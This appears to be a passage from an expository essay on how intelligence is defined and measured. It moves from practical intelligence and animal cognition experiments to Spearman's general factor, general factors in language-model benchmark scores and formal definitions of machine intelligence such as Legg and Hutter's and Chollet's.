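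Sternberg and his colleagues measured practical intelligence with tests of tacit knowledge, which is what people learn on the job without being taught. A manager might read about a conflict with a superior and rate several ways of dealing with it. Ratings closer to those of successful managers earn a higher score. They claimed that these tests revealed a general practical intelligence that was distinct from academic intelligence and predicted success in life at least as well.

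*Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (Gottfredson, 2003) is the most detailed attack on this claim. Gottfredson argued that the evidence came from a small set of poorly documented studies in five occupations, and that Sternberg's group had reported their results selectively. Her main objection was that such studies could not support the claim whatever they found, because knowing how to succeed in management and in the army may be separate bodies of knowledge. To show that one practical intelligence underlies both, a researcher would have to test the same people on many kinds of practical knowledge and find that those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest.

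Sternberg published a reply the same year, but Gottfredson had the stronger case on this point. The spatial researchers had thousands of students, a test that anybody could give, and evidence that it improved predictions made from other scores. Research on practical intelligence was much weaker on all three counts. According to Hambrick and colleagues, IQ-type tests predict performance in job training with correlations averaging around 0.50, so any new measure has a strong competitor. A firm may still do well to test for tacit knowledge, without having to call that knowledge a second kind of intelligence.

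### Gibbons, elephants and their equipment

Animals can't tell a tester that the apparatus is awkward. In early string-pulling experiments, researchers laid strings on a flat surface with food tied to the far end. Other apes and many monkeys pulled the food in, but gibbons did badly, which some researchers took as a sign of lower intelligence.

Gibbons swing from branches by their long, hooked fingers, and their short thumbs make it hard to pick up anything lying flat. In *A Study of Problem Solving by Gibbons*, Benjamin Beck (1967) took this into account by raising strings attached to food to about shoulder height, where a gibbon could hook them easily. The animals then pulled in the food. Raising the strings removed construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, without making the problem any easier to understand.

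Pulling a string may not require much understanding, since an animal that tugs at random will see the food come closer and keep pulling. But that objection applies equally to the monkeys and apes that had passed, so it is no reason to rank gibbons below them.

Elephants had a similar problem with the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970 with chimpanzees. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal's head where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own head, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Daniel Povinelli (1989) tried this with two Asian elephants, and both failed, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food.

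Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss suspected that the earlier mirror had been too small and out of reach (*Self-recognition in an Asian Elephant*, 2006). They built one about 2.5 metres square, strong enough for an elephant to lean on, and put it inside the enclosure of three females at the Bronx Zoo. The elephants looked behind it and used it to examine parts of their own bodies. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross painted above her eye. She ignored an invisible mark on the other side of her head, so the feel or smell of the paint can't explain the touching.

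The other two elephants didn't touch their marks, so the positive result on the standard test comes from one elephant. The team had changed the mirror's position as well as its size, and used different elephants, so the result can't be credited to the size alone. Elephants regularly cover themselves with mud and dust, and one that recognises itself may have no interest in another spot. The two failures are therefore poor evidence that those elephants don't recognise themselves. The one clear success is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain how an elephant without the ability would have found the mark.

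Both cases involve anthropocentric bias, the habit of overlooking an ability because an animal doesn't show it as a human would. A human experimenter can pick up a string that is lying flat and see his whole body in a small mirror, so he has no reason to notice that the test also depends on being able to do these things.

### A task made for fish

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) based a test on a problem that cleaner wrasse face in the wild. These fish live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. Clients that live nearby will wait their turn, but visitors passing through will go to another cleaner if they have to wait. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can therefore eat from both.

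In the laboratory, two plates of different colours stood in for the clients, with the same food on each. If the animal ate from the "permanent" plate first, the experimenter took the other one away. If it ate from the "temporary" plate first, it could eat from both. Adult cleaners quickly learned to eat from the temporary plate first, and relearned the task when the experimenters swapped the plates' roles. Most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans were still no better than chance after 100 trials.

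Young cleaner fish also did badly on the task, so Salwiczek and colleagues thought the adults had learned a specific rule from long experience on the reef. They did not claim that fish are smarter than apes. Wismer and colleagues (2014) later supported the learning explanation by showing that cleaners from a socially simpler reef did worse.

Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2014) found that three grey parrots could solve the problem, though parrots don't clean other animals. Later experiments showed that the apes' and monkeys' failure depended on details of the procedure. Prétôt and colleagues (2016) got better results from capuchins by changing the set-up, for instance by running it on a computer. Pigeons failed at first, but Zentall and colleagues (2017) found that they learned to choose well when they had to wait between making a choice and getting the food.

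The delay probably helped because both plates immediately provide the same food. An animal that chooses the permanent plate eats at once and only later misses out on a second helping. In earlier work, primates had easily learned to pick an option that gave them twice as much food immediately. So the original task seems to have tested the ability to resist an instant reward, or to connect a choice with its later effects, at least as much as the ability to work out which plate was better.

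The case shows how much a ranking of species depends on who supplies the task, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer the fish's task to the ape's. Judging either animal's general intelligence would require many tasks, and researchers would still have to decide how to choose and weight them.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Each of these researchers made a test fairer to an animal that had failed. But a more generous test can also credit an animal with abilities it doesn't have. The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited around 1904. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Von Osten charged nothing and believed Hans's abilities were real. A commission of experts found no trickery, and Hans often answered correctly even when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the questions.

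The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by varying what the questioner knew. He might hold up a number card without looking at it and ask Hans to tap out the number. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and almost always wrong when the questioner didn't know it or was out of his sight. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely. Without knowing it, they leaned forward slightly as Hans started tapping, then relaxed and raised their heads a tiny amount when he reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

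Pfungst then took the horse's role himself. He asked people to think of a number, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he saw them move. This worked with nearly everybody he tried.

The audience had therefore made both errors at once, crediting Hans with arithmetic and missing his remarkable skill at reading human movement, which nobody had thought to test. To prevent the false credit, Pfungst made sure that the person giving the test didn't know the answer. Unlike most safeguards that testers use, this doesn't make arithmetic any harder for a horse that can really do it.

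Another safeguard, Morgan's canon, has greater drawbacks. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. His terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it learn this by putting its head through the railings in one place after another until the gate happened to open. A visitor who hadn't seen that might have thought the dog understood latches.

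The canon protects well against stories like the one about Hans. But a clever critic can nearly always think of a lower process that would produce the same behaviour, such as a long chain of learned associations. Anyone who applies the canon to each experiment separately will therefore keep denying an ability that an animal has, however many experiments the animal passes. Morgan partly foresaw this problem, and in a later edition he added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal is capable of it.

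It is also unclear what makes one process "lower" than another. Explaining five tasks by five separate tricks may be more complicated than explaining them by one general ability, even if each trick is simpler than that ability. A fairer rule would be to prefer the explanation that better predicts what the animal will do in a new situation, as Pfungst's did when he hid the questioner from Hans.

### An inflated picture of human ability

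Critics who apply Morgan's canon usually compare the animal with a person, and tend to assume they know how the person does the task. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, calls the resulting mistake "anthropofabulation", which means treating human performance as the standard for an ability and also exaggerating how well humans perform. The animal then falls short of a standard that most people don't meet either.

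Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) tested four capuchin monkeys with a trap tube, a clear horizontal tube with a pit in the middle of its floor. A monkey could use a stick to push a treat out of the tube, but if she pushed from the wrong end, the treat fell into the pit. Only one of the four, Roberta, learned to push from the correct end. The experimenters then turned the tube over so that the pit pointed upwards and could no longer catch anything, but Roberta kept avoiding it. The experimenters concluded that she had learned a rule about which end to use and didn't understand why it worked.

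Silva, Page and Silva (2005) gave adult humans similar problems, and the adults also tended to avoid the trap after it had become harmless. They presumably understood that things don't fall upwards, but avoiding the trap had no disadvantage, so they had no reason to stop. The same behaviour therefore can't show that Roberta didn't understand traps.

As a remedy, Buckner proposes a principle from David Hume, who held that an explanation of a mental operation shared by people and animals should apply to both. Researchers would give people and animals the same test under the same conditions, and look at what people do before deciding what an animal must do to pass.

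The principle doesn't imply that an animal using a simple rule is as clever as a human, even if adults often rely on such rules too. An adult who avoided the harmless trap could explain afterwards that it no longer mattered, or could build a working trap from a drawing. That would be separate evidence of competence, and Roberta supplied nothing like it. The human results remove one piece of evidence against her, which leaves the question of her competence open rather than settled.

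### Narrow definitions and faulty formats

One practical way to sort these cases is to keep the definition fixed and change only how the subject takes the test. If the ability then appears, the problem was the test's format. Beck's gibbons are the clearest example. Researchers already agreed on measuring whether the animals could pull in food with a string, and the gibbons did so once the strings were raised. The format was probably also the problem for the elephants, although the evidence comes mainly from Happy. It was partly the problem for the primates that failed the two-plate test, since changes to the procedure helped the capuchins.

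A talent search that defines talent as skill with numbers or words would miss a student gifted at picturing solid objects, even if it printed its papers more clearly, read them aloud or allowed more time. The organisers would have to decide that spatial ability counts and then add a test for it. The racetrack experts raise the same kind of question, because their skill falls outside a definition based on novel problems by design. Whether to widen that definition depends on what the score is for, and more data on handicapping wouldn't settle that. Practical intelligence would also need a wider definition, but there is too little evidence that it is a single ability to say that the tests missed it.

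The market children fall between the two groups. If arithmetic means getting the right total for a customer, the school test had a faulty format and the market was a better test. If it means working with numbers apart from any goods, the school test measured the market children's ability correctly, and the pretend market was partly unfair to the schoolchildren. A teacher who wants the market children to learn algebra needs to know that they can already work out totals for customers, which is a skill to build on, but can't yet work with numbers alone.

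The two Nobel laureates Terman missed don't fit either description well. His definition may have been too narrow for them, but a cutoff of 125 would have admitted Shockley without changing the definition or the test. Terman would then have had to follow several times as many children, and almost none of them would have won a Nobel Prize.

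## If abilities rise together, does the choice of tests matter?

To a large extent, people who do well on the abilities a test measures also do well on those it leaves out, so the omissions matter less than they otherwise would. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

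He also concluded that it hardly matters which tests a psychologist uses to measure g, as long as the tests are many and varied. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". If he was right, disputes over definitions matter much less than they seem to. One committee might fill its battery with vocabulary and arithmetic, and another with puzzles and mazes, but both would rank people in nearly the same order.

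Even if different batteries measure the same g, a battery could still leave out abilities that g doesn't predict well. The evidence that batteries share a g is much stronger than the evidence that g predicts the abilities they omit.

### How psychologists calculate a general factor

In Spearman's model, each score is a mixture of g and something peculiar to the test:

score = (loading × g) + specific part

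If scores and g are both in standard-deviation units, a test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific parts are unrelated to one another, so two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Psychologists cannot observe g, so they estimate each test's loading on it from the correlations between tests. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with puzzles. The square of the vocabulary loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that g accounts for, which averages about 50% here.

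This procedure is a simple case of factor analysis. Three loadings can usually be found to match any three correlations, so the fit in this example is no evidence for the model. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so the model can fail to fit, and the psychologist may then need more factors.

Many researchers use a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. This sum, called the first component, accounts for 66% of the variation in the example, compared with 50% for g. Major (2010) explains in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* that the method overstates g because it doesn't separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. The overstatement is worst when there are few tests. Even with four uncorrelated tests, the first component would account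 for 25% of the variation.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They run the same calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers, and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random numbers.

Spearman's principle follows from his model because the parts of the scores specific to each test partly cancel out when a psychologist adds up many tests. If every test has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, any two tests correlate at only 0.49, but the totals of two ten-test batteries with no test in common correlate at about 0.91.

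### The same g from different batteries

The best evidence for the principle comes from people who took several batteries. Wendy Johnson and four colleagues (2004) analysed three batteries taken by the same group and found that the three g factors were completely correlated. In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones, so the result didn't depend on a typical selection of IQ tests. The seamen were also very close in age, so older people doing better on everything can't explain it.

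Four of the five batteries had g factors that correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. The fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, consists of four similar pattern-completion tasks, and its g factor had correlations with the others as low as 0.77.

Children's tests also agree well. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) reports strong correlations between the general factors of six intelligence tests in five samples of 83 to 200 children and adolescents.

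The near-perfect correlations are between factors that a statistical model has estimated after allowing for error in each test. Two actual scores for the same person would agree less closely. Small batteries are a bigger problem. Major drew random batteries of two, four and eight tests from a large study of twins raised apart, and concluded that g factors from small batteries are too inaccurate for theoretical research.

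The mix of tests can also affect g. Major describes an earlier study by Floyd and colleagues in which 43% of the tests measured verbal knowledge or literacy. A verbal comprehension test had higher loadings on g than the other tests compared, often 1 or more, as if verbal comprehension and g were the same thing. Spearman's principle therefore works for a broad battery, but researchers still have to decide what counts as broad.

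### The same correlations without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the positive manifold doesn't require a general ability. He imagined that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 500, any two tests will share about 250. That is half of what each test uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. A psychologist who analysed these scores would find a single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, although no single ability had produced it.

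More generally, if one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, their expected correlation is √(pq), or √p × √q. Spearman's model also makes each correlation the product of two loadings, so these correlations fit both theories equally well. The results with several batteries don't show which theory is right either. Ten tests that each use a random half of the bonds would together miss only about 1 bond in 1,000, so two large batteries would give nearly the same total on Thomson's theory too.

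Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities correlate because they help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches her facts and more words. Abilities that started out unrelated will therefore correlate in adults. Van der Maas later described g in this model as "an index variable without a causal role" (quoted in Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026, *More than "just 1 g"?*). In this model, g summarizes a person's abilities without causing them, much as the Dow Jones average summarizes share prices.

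Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed process overlap. They argue that solving a problem takes several mental processes, some specific to one kind of problem and others, such as controlling attention, used in many kinds. On this account, a person who has trouble controlling attention will do worse on many tests, even though attention is only one of the processes involved.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from a psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap explain the pattern without a single cause. The pattern is well established, and for some purposes its cause makes no difference. An employer can use a broad test to predict success in training just as well if g is only a summary of test scores.

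The cause matters much more for an ability that nobody has tested. If a single capacity limits all thinking, a new mental test will probably correlate with the old ones. In Thomson's theory, the correlation depends on how many bonds the new test shares with them, which could be very few. In mutualism, it depends on whether the ability developed alongside the others, and a skill that a child never practised may not have benefited from their growth.

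Factor analysis can't show how g relates to an ability nobody has tested, because researchers calculate a test's loading from people's scores on it. The seamen's batteries were varied, but psychologists had chosen every test in them. To find out how g relates to pricing vegetables at a market stall, a researcher would have to add that task to the battery.

Even among the abilities that psychologists do test, g typically accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. If a test has a g loading of 0.7, about half the variation in its scores is still unexplained, so a person with a high g can be mediocre on that test. That is why spatial scores could still add information in the talent searches.

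### A general factor in language models

Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly across language models than across people. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation between those tests as 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled a store of learned knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The models they studied are now several generations old.

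Newer models give a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks were redundant, and built a set of tests called NeuroCognition to measure more basic abilities.

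NeuroCognition has three tests, adapted from ones that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the model has to find the missing cell in a grid of patterns. In the spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that earlier searches have shown to be empty. In the Wisconsin card test, it has to sort cards by an unstated rule and work out the new rule when the old one stops working.

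Haznitrama and colleagues gave the tests to ten models. Overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as Spearman's principle would predict. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with those averages at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

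The differences from people are clearer. Human volunteers got about 44% of the matrices right when the patterns were made of letters and symbols, while people in an earlier study averaged 81% on the picture version. The models generally did worse with pictures. In the box test, people mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and they scored close to the maximum when they had a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. When the experimenters added text to the pictures, one of GPT-5's scores on this test rose from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

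Only 9 to 11 volunteers took each test, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better with pictures. But the comparison shows why evidence about g in people doesn't necessarily apply to models. People who can follow a written description of boxes can nearly always follow a picture of them too, so a test battery for people seldom needs to include both.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

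The research group Epoch AI has turned the positive manifold into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, together with a slope that says how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score about 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score about 73%. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so two models that share no benchmark can end up on the same scale if other models connect their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

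This method assumes that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, and it publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

There is decent evidence that a single number can capture much of a model's performance. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics benchmark is nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

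### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, done to find what the single number missed. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all of its largest benchmark weights were positive. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the lowest scorers.

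The analysts had to use similar models to fill in missing scores, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. Still, Claudiness fits what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time, mainly coding and other tasks that a model carries out on its own.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component is so large. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, and the scores rise together anyway.

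Benchmark scores look about the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but untested abilities differ. In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at a task nobody has thought of. In the contingent world, it would improve at that task only by luck, because nobody had worked on it.

The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training on fairly unselected text from the web. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to give models an unusual benchmark and check whether their scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers included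 in the training data, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual for a model.

### Why models' scores rise together

Researchers who study g in people sample a population that nobody designed, whereas AI researchers study products. Several aspects of how companies build these products would make scores on different tests correlate positively (a "positive manifold") even if no general ability caused the correlation.

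Newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Even if the two benchmarks were related only through release date, their scores would still correlate at √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58. Height and vocabulary correlate in children in much the same way, because both increase with age.

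Model size has a similar effect, as Kearns argued. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share both strengths and gaps. Developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at and try to improve on all of them at once. Schools do something similar with children, but developers also design each new generation of models to beat the previous one on a published list of tests.

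Three analyses removed one of these influences and then measured how much of the general pattern was left.

| Analysis | Influence removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Share of variation in the first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

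The measures differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Zhu's estimate of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7. Much of the pattern remained in all three analyses, so model size and the passage of time don't fully explain it.

The adjusted figures aren't a pure measure of general ability either. If general ability improves every year, subtracting the effect of release date removes much of that improvement. The adjustment also leaves in other influences, such as one company's advantage in being able to outspend its rivals on every skill in the same month.

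### Are recent models becoming more specialised?

Another way to reduce the effect of release date is to compare models from the same period. Krakauer did this with one benchmark of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. The share fell to 64% in the last period, when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer thinks the general factor weakened because developers had begun to specialise.

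The last period contains only four models, too few for any statistical test. Even with seven models, Krakauer's randomly shuffled scores produced a first component of about 64% or more one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. By then the best models also scored nearly full marks on some of the older benchmarks. When all the models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if the abilities still rise together.

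On five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. That comparison is better, but it includes only seven models from each period. When Krakauer pooled all the periods, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found mostly negative correlations in what was left, which suggested trade-offs between abilities such as knowledge and coding. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because once a model's general level is removed, a score above that level on one benchmark has to be balanced by scores below it on others. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally, the average correlation will be around −0.25 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

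Other researchers have found several factors in benchmark scores, but the number depends heavily on the method. Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's study and five in Kearns's, which used a different set of tasks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used data from 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, found eight factors with a looser rule for how many to keep. They report that average scores hide differences in models' skill profiles.

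New kinds of test can also reveal additional factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creativity in six areas and found a common creativity factor. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Models that reason equally well may therefore differ in creativity, although controlling for reasoning does not rule out every other general influence on their scores.

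Zhu also ran a more practical test, predicting scores on hidden benchmarks. The data covered 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with simpler, linear methods, which worked best, but the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

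The 77% is good evidence that one number can predict a lot. But Zhu always left the other three work benchmarks in the data, so the prediction was based partly on similar tests. The result doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted professional work before such benchmarks existed.

### How far the objection succeeds

Spearman's principle holds up well for ranking people by general mental ability. A psychologist who has given a dozen varied tests could replace half of them and get nearly the same ranking. A school that uses only four pattern puzzles can't rely on the principle, and neither can one that wants to know which pupils would make good engineers. For an ability outside the usual test batteries, g gives at best a rough prediction, and only if someone has measured how the two are related.

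For AI systems, the objection that abilities rise together holds mainly when comparing generations. Almost any broad set of benchmarks would rank the best models of 2026 above those of 2023. A general index is less helpful to a company choosing between two models released in the same month, because they usually differ much less in overall ability than an old model and a new one. The benchmarks closest to the company's own work are more useful for that choice.

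The objection is weakest for abilities of AI systems that no benchmark covers. If the contingent explanation is even partly right, scores rise together because developers work on everything that customers value and benchmarks measure. Abilities that nobody measures might then correlate much less with the rest, so high correlations among the measured abilities can't justify leaving the others untested.

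## What do the main definitions of machine intelligence leave out?

AI researchers have variously defined machine intelligence as the ability to succeed at any goal, learn quickly, match an educated adult, or do paid work. Each definition leaves out abilities that another counts, so a system can be close to AGI under one definition and far from it under another.

### Success in every environment

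*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter based it on what most of the definitions they collected from psychologists and AI researchers had in common. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. The definition names no particular abilities, such as memory or planning. Legg and Hutter see intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities a system has, which may include some that no human has.

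In their mathematical version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that detects the bias can do better.

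The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

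The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

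Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, and so weights of 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.001. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that collects 0.4 in each scores 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.001), or about 0.125, which is more than a hundred times the specialist's score. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low rating to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and place it below a crude program that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

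Complex abilities therefore add very little to the score on their own. A hospital would take an enormously long program to describe, so skill at running one would have almost no weight. An agent that could learn hospital management from scratch would probably score well anyway, because it would also do well in millions of simpler environments. But a system trained only to run hospitals could score poorly, even though a hospital might want to buy it.

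Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave out how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. But the highest possible score then belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment.

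### The choice of reference machine

Just as a program's length depends on the language it is written in, Legg and Hutter's K depends on a "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for something that takes a million bits to describe, but it can change the weights a great deal, since ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

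Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of weights can distort an intelligence score. They described an environment in which one first action brings the full reward forever and the other brings nothing, then gave this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent scores above 0.999 if its first action happens to be the right one and below 0.001 if it doesn't, however clever the agent is afterwards.

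Leike and Hutter also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI scores close to zero with some reference machines. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had admitted that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Their proofs show that somebody has to choose the machine, much as the makers of an IQ test have to choose its subtests, because the mathematics doesn't determine the choice. The proofs don't show that a sensible choice would give silly results.

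### People against a simple learning program

The formula is a definition, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that it isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. A tester has to pick a manageable sample of environments instead. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built such a test and gave it to 20 university staff and doctoral students and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

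The test had seven exercises. In each, the player moved around a small network of three to nine cells with two other characters, Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. Both characters repeated a fixed sequence of moves. The player could see every cell but had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. People saw coloured squares and plain symbols. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues avoided symbols, such as a skull and crossbones, that would identify Evil.

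Average rewards could range from −1 to 1, with 0 expected from random play. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% range for the people's true average of about 0.09 below Q-learning's to about 0.05 above it, so people could have a small advantage on this test but not a large one.

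The experimenters chose the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, with 1,000 sessions for each, while the people had only the instructions. The test was much narrower than the definition, because Good and Evil never reacted to the player.

Although the test result suggested that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider it very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had missed the real difference and was probably not general enough. They were surely right, though it is slightly awkward to reject a test for contradicting what everybody already believed, because a new measure should be able to surprise people. The test gave people no way to use language, knowledge of the world or their understanding of other people, and the designers had carefully removed any symbols whose meaning people might recognise.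 In trying to be fair to the program, they removed most of what people normally bring to a problem.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly

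intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

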